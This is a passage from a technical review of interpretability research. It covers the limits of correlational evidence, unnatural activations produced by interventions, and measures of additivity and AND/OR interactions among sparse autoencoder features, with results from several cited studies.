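Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than existing ones and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Even so, *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used their labels to choose which neurons to edit when removing knowledge from a model, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow circuits through fine-tuning.

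### Why firing patterns can't replace interventions

Since interventions have so many complications, one might hope that enough data about ordinary activations would make them unnecessary. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that it doesn't in general. Let $x$ be the activations on a prompt and $F(x)$ the output that follows from them. Choose a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, pick one observed point $x_1$, and define

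$$G(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

The extra term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F$ and $G give identical outputs on those prompts. Any statistic of the observed data, such as a correlation or co-activation count, is therefore the same for both. If we change the activations by $\Delta$, the effect under $G$ differs from the effect under $F$ by $\zeta\cdot\Delta$. When $\Delta$ has any component outside the observed directions, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this difference any positive or negative number, so the observations don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

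This ambiguity exists only when one has the data alone. With access to the model, one can resolve it by computing the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each activation changes slightly. Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on four models and a range of tasks, including naming capitals and simple addition. They removed SAE features one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The table shows how often each method predicted the direction of the change, when there was one. The probe is a linear fit between a feature's signal and the output across prompts.

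| Model | Gradient | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than a coin toss, but it may not mostly be predicting the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues also count a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that never fires there, however important the feature is at earlier positions. In a related analysis, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect and the probe predicted almost none for about a third of the feature and task pairs in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models.

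The outcome measured here is also the model's answer, which is many steps away from the feature. Firing patterns may well predict effects on the next layer better, and Balcells and colleagues found that the average effect rose with their similarity scores. But the proof still applies to that case if removing the feature moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the text.

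Gradients can't detect an interaction between two features, because the predicted effect of removing both is always the sum of the predicted effects of removing each. For an AND computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-10)$ with both inputs at 10, the output is 10 and the slope is 1 for each input. The gradient therefore predicts a loss of 10 from removing either input and 20 from removing both, but the true loss is 10 in all three cases. For an OR that has levelled off at its maximum, both slopes are zero, so the gradient predicts no loss even when both inputs are removed. Gradients are useful for finding candidate inputs, but testing the four conditions requires actually removing them.

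### Features that never fire apart

Some pairs of upstream features may always fire together in natural text. For such a pair, the "only A" condition exists only because the experimenter creates it. Suppose A and B always have the same value, and consider three possible rules for D:

| A | B | Smaller of A and B | Larger of A and B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
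| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The first rule is a graded AND, the second a graded OR and the third a sum. They differ only in the last row, which never occurs in natural text. An intervention will show which rule the layer's weights implement. But training never favored one rule over another, so the result may be an accident of how the weights turned out.

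Interventions often produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found them with several standard methods, including replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Mixing two natural activations can also create an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, so that $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the circle. The same problem arises for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Two features that always fire together are an extreme case, since their natural values lie on a single line.

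Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. A pernicious departure can produce exactly the result the hypothesis predicts, but through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In a gate test, for example, D might switch off in the "only A" condition because the odd combination drove some neuron far outside its usual range.

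To test how well researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 and three larger models. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest activation the test prompts produced, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed activations past that threshold. They ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could identify the interventions that had succeeded only because of a planted pathway.

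On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of how far the edited activations were from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the false successes, which were if anything closer to natural activations than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen had a better check, which was to force every later neuron to stay within its natural range and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons had left their range, but unreliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

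In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring for tests on GPT-2 small, but the check has a known blind spot. The interventions also aimed to swap one natural state for another, such as singular for plural, whereas a test that separates two features that always occur together has to create a less natural state. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes of one optimised type of intervention depended on unusual neuron values.

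The best check on a removal result is to find natural examples of "only A" and "only B" and see whether D behaves there as it does after the corresponding removal. For the Estonia feature, Neuronpedia's firing rates imply that the place-name input fires without the Baltic one on at least 4,300 tokens in 10 million. The Baltic input may fire alone much less often, and a researcher might have to write sentences about Latvia or Lithuania to look for such cases. If none of the sentences produce one, removal is the only way to test that condition. It would then be sensible to lower the place-name feature in steps, and to do a second run that keeps the neurons in the next MLP block within their natural range. If D drops only when those neurons can leave that range, the drop isn't evidence of a gate that the model uses.

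## Measuring how far joint effects depart from a sum

The four-condition test produces four values of a downstream feature, and one number can summarise how far they depart from a sum. Let $g$ be the response, which can be any quantity that one measures after editing the activations, such as the value of a downstream feature or the model's score for a word. Write $g(AB)$ for the response with both features kept, $g(A)$ and $g(B)$ for the response with only one kept, and $g(\varnothing)$ for the response with neither. The pairwise interaction is

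$$I = g(AB) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing).$$

If A adds the same amount whether or not B is there, $I$ is zero. The table shows the other cases.

| Function | g(AB) | g(A) | g(B) | g(∅) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the coefficient on the AND term when we write a boolean function as a weighted sum of $a$, $b$ and $a$ AND $b$. It doesn't distinguish a sum from a copy, so telling them apart also requires looking at $g(A)$ and $g(B)$.

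The sign of an interaction is easy to misread in removal experiments. A positive interaction means that removing both inputs does less damage than the sum of the damages from removing each alone. This happens with an AND, where removing both inputs does no more damage than removing one. A negative interaction means that the joint damage is larger than that sum, as with an OR or with GPT-2's name movers and their backups.

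### Sixteen features at once

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala extend this idea from two features to sixteen. On each prompt, they choose one layer and one token position and take the sixteen most active SAE features. They subtract the contributions of some of these features from the model's activation and leave everything else in place, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Then they run the remaining layers and record one number, such as how much higher the model scores the correct form of a verb than the wrong one.

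Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so the researchers sample 384, giving each feature an even chance of staying. They use 256 of these to fit an additive formula,

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of features kept and $\theta_i$ is the effect of feature $i$. The other 128 subsets serve as a test. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in the response that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained:

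$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,(g(S))}.$$

A value of 0.05 means single-feature effects account for 95% of the variation. A second version, $\mathrm{SAR}_2$, adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.

Two-input gates provide a scale for reading these numbers. Take an AND with all four rows of the truth table equally likely:

| A | B | A AND B | Best additive fit | Error |
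|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The average squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the output is 3/16, so SAR is 1/3. For any function of two inputs, the error has the size $I/4$ in every row, which gives

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{I^2}{16\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}.$$

An OR has the same squared interaction and variance as an AND, so its SAR is also 1/3. For XOR, $I^2$ is 4 and the variance is 1/4, so its SAR is 1, which means single-feature effects explain none of the variance. A sum has a SAR of 0.

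Squaring $I$ removes its sign, so SAR can't distinguish an AND from an OR. Keeping each feature with a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2 would separate them, since the value for an AND falls to 1/7 and the value for an OR rises to 3/5. Ma, Mei and Sala repeated some measurements at 3/4, but they did so to check whether adding pairs still improved the predictions, and found that it did.

### Mostly additive, with small interactions

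The main results cover 18 settings (six behaviours in each of three models), with 1,000 prompts per setting. The table shows the SAR of the median prompt.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a pronoun in a biography | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling facts | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
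| Mary and John sentences | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Deciding which number is greater | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

All 18 values are far below 1/3. On a typical prompt, the features' separate effects account for 92% to 98.5% of the variation in the model's answer.

The medians were also above zero in all 57 settings the researchers tried, including other layers and smaller models. That alone means little, because SAR is an average of squares and can't be negative. The control is more informative. When the response was a linear function of the edited activation, so that no interaction was possible, the residual was zero to about twelve decimal places.

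Pairs of features explain much of what the additive formula misses. The researchers ranked the test subsets by predicted response and compared that ranking with the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. The correlation averaged 0.9782 with single-feature effects alone and 0.9959 with pairs included, and adding pairs raised it in all 18 settings. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random three-feature terms gave worse results every time, so the gain doesn't come just from having more terms to fit. But the correlation was already about 0.98 without interactions, so they could improve it only slightly.

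Ma, Mei and Sala tested whether this near-additivity is specific to SAE features or would appear with any decomposition of the same activations. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same space. The SAE features had the lower median SAR in every setting. The largest differences were several-fold. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. For number comparison in Mistral, the two medians were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

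Part of the gap comes from curves in the effects of single features. The test turns each SAE feature either fully on or fully off, and two points always lie on a straight line, so it can't detect a curve in one feature's effect. Removing a mixture changes several features by fractions of their values, so the same curve counts as an interaction between mixtures. The comparison is good evidence that SAE features suit an additive description better than random mixtures do, but it doesn't show that there are few gates among the features.

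The researchers also tested GPT-2 small, though only on copying names, using SAEs released by Joseph Bloom, who also trained the SAEs for the GPT-2 study. The median SAR was 0.298 at layer 4 and 0.013 at layer 10. The layer 4 value is close to that of a pure AND or OR, but it reflects every nonlinear step between that layer and the output. Pairs of features accounted for only 34% of the layer 4 residual, so most of it involved three or more features or was error from fitting the formula to a limited sample. In the larger models, SAR also usually fell with depth, and it fell for the random mixtures in eight of nine comparisons, which suggests that some of the decline comes from having fewer layers left to run.

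### How many gates a small residual allows

It would be a mistake to read a SAR of 0.02 as a sign that there are no gates. Suppose that a response depends on 16 features, that some pairs of them add 1 only when both are present, and that each remaining feature adds 1 by itself. If there are $k$ such pairs, SAR is $k/(64 - 5k)$:

| Pairs that form an AND | Separate features | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.017 |
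| 2 | 12 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.333 |

The medians in the 18 main settings range from 0.015 to 0.082. One perfect AND among 14 separate features gives almost the same value as the lowest median, and the highest median lies between the values for three and four ANDs. The results are evidence against the strongest features mostly working in gated pairs of similar strength, but they are consistent with a few gates on every prompt.

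They are equally compatible with no gates. If the response is $t - 0.027t^2$, where $t$ is the number of features kept, it levels off, so the first feature adds 0.97 and the sixteenth adds only 0.16. SAR is again about 0.017, but now each of the 120 pairs has the same small negative interaction of −0.054. Levelling off is common in neural networks. For example, adding a feature makes the vector longer, so the rescaling step before each block can cause levelling off by shrinking the other features.

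Ma, Mei and Sala also varied the number of features from 6 to 20 in Gemma-3 1B, which helps to choose between these explanations. As they added features, the median residual rose from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying, from 0.055 to 0.069 for the Mary and John sentences, and from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers. If a gate or two among the strongest features had caused the residual, adding weaker, separate features would have diluted it. So the interactions seem to be spread over many features. They could come from many gates or from one general curve. A list of the signed pairwise interactions would help to tell which, but the study publishes only their total contribution, without the signs.

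An average over subsets can also be zero even when the features form a gate. For example, a response might be on when at least two of three features are on. With the third feature off, the other two form an AND, and $I$ is +1. With the third feature on, they form an OR, and $I$ is −1. The average is zero for every pair, so adding pair terms to the formula wouldn't improve the fit.

The measured interaction also depends on the size of the intervention. Halving each removal lowered SAR in eight of nine settings. This is expected of any smooth function, which is closer to linear over a shorter distance, but it can also happen with a perfect gate. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 10)$ outputs 10 when both inputs are 10. Setting either or both inputs to 0 gives an output of 0, so the interaction is $10 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 10$. Reducing the inputs to 5 instead gives 5 when one is reduced and 0 when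 both are, so the interaction is $10 - 5 - 5 + 0 = 0$.

Finally, the choice of response measure can create interactions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that split each feature's contribution into a part along the main direction of variation in the activations and a part perpendicular to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the two parts separately raised the prediction error by a total of 2.23 over the 50 most important features, whereas removing each feature whole raised it by 1.99. The effects were therefore not additive even for parts of the same feature. The paper notes that this measure of error is nonlinear.

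Ma, Mei and Sala avoid that problem in their main experiments by using the model's raw scores for words, before they are converted into probabilities. Their highest residual comes from an experiment that measured accuracy instead. They added up to 16 steering directions, one in each of 16 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, and tested the model on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. SAR was 0.64 with single effects and 0.39 with pairs. But each answer is marked right or wrong, so a small shift in the scores doesn't affect accuracy until it changes which option ranks first. This threshold would produce interactions even if the directions' effects on the scores were purely additive.

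### ANDs and ORs between words

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses almost the same arithmetic on the words of a prompt in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023). They choose some of the words, mask every subset of them, and record the model's score for the next word each time. They then write each score as a sum of AND terms, which count when all their words are present, and OR terms, which count when at least one is. If the sum has no OR terms, the AND effect of two words is $I$ with all the other chosen words masked.

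Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, applied this to ten words per prompt, which takes 1,024 runs of the model. They report that 50 to 150 terms are usually enough to match the score on all the masked prompts. In one example, an AND of "strong" and "spatial" adds 0.87 to the score for "variation". Their main finding is that when two of the more advanced models predicted the same word, the terms they had in common accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. A model typically had only 2 to 22 of these shared terms, while its 58 to 78 unshared terms largely cancelled each other out. The experiment used only 20 prompts from each of two datasets.

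The measurements don't determine whether an effect is labelled AND or OR. Suppose that the score rises by 1 when either of two words is present, and also by 1 when both are. One OR term of +1 describes this exactly, but so do three terms without an OR: +1 for the first word, +1 for the second and −1 for their AND. Lou and colleagues let an optimiser divide each score between the two kinds of term so that the total size of all the terms is as small as possible. Here it would choose the single OR term, but the model need not contain anything that corresponds to that term.

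Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) object in *SPEX* that AND terms of this kind amplify noise. The term for all ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if the scores have independent errors of the same size, the term's error is about 32 times as large. They use a different expansion, in which each term is an average over the masked prompts and the same errors shrink by a factor of 32. SAR is based on this expansion when every feature has an even chance of staying. Lou and colleagues deal with noise by letting each score shift during the fit by up to 1% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked prompts.

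An AND between two words also doesn't show where the model combines them. The combination could happen in any layer, at any position, and through any kind of feature or neuron.

### Using a downstream feature as the response

To apply this method to the claim about GPT-2, one would keep the interventions but measure the value of a feature one layer later instead of the model's answer. Each edited run of the next layer gives the values of all 24,576 downstream features at once, so 384 runs on a token would provide data on all of them.

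For a single candidate gate, it helps to divide $I$ by the total effect of the two inputs, $g(AB) - g(\varnothing)$. The result is +1 for an AND, −1 for an OR and 0 for a sum, whatever the feature's units, and intermediate cases fall between these values. The table is for a downstream feature with the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - t)$, with both inputs set to 10.

| t | Both kept | One kept | Neither | I | I divided by the total effect |
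|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A feature can therefore be a third of the way from a sum to an AND. This graded measure suits SAE features better than a yes or no, and it doesn't require a cutoff for when a feature counts as "on".

The $t$ in the table may belong to the downstream SAE, whose encoder can turn copied inputs into a gate. We can check for this by computing $I$ again on the encoder's weighted sum before the ReLU. That sum is linear in the residual stream, so an interaction there must come from the layer's attention or MLP block. If $I$ is positive after the ReLU but zero before it, the gate comes from the SAE.

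In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) made a similar measurement on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells rather than on text. The procedure, similar to that of a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), was to set a feature to zero, leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and record the change in each downstream feature. Kendiukhov removed the members of eight groups of three features, singly and together. Among 5,000 cases with a clear effect on a downstream feature, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects in 94.1% and larger in 0.14%.

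The measurements suggest the opposite of Kendiukhov's conclusion that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once. If three features could substitute for one another, as in an OR, removing one would have little effect and removing all three would have a large effect, but this pattern almost never occurred. In an AND of three features, removing any one would have the same effect as removing all three, so the joint effect would be a third of the sum of the individual effects. The average ratio for groups from the same biological pathway was 0.59.

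That is not good evidence for ANDs either. Each group combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier feature may produce a later one. If A produces B and B produces D, removing A, B or both has the same effect on D, just as with an AND. Kendiukhov also divided each change by the spread of the feature's values. A larger intervention can increase that spread, so effects that add up may appear to fall short of their sum. A version of the experiment for GPT-2 should take all the upstream features from one layer and record the raw change in the downstream feature.
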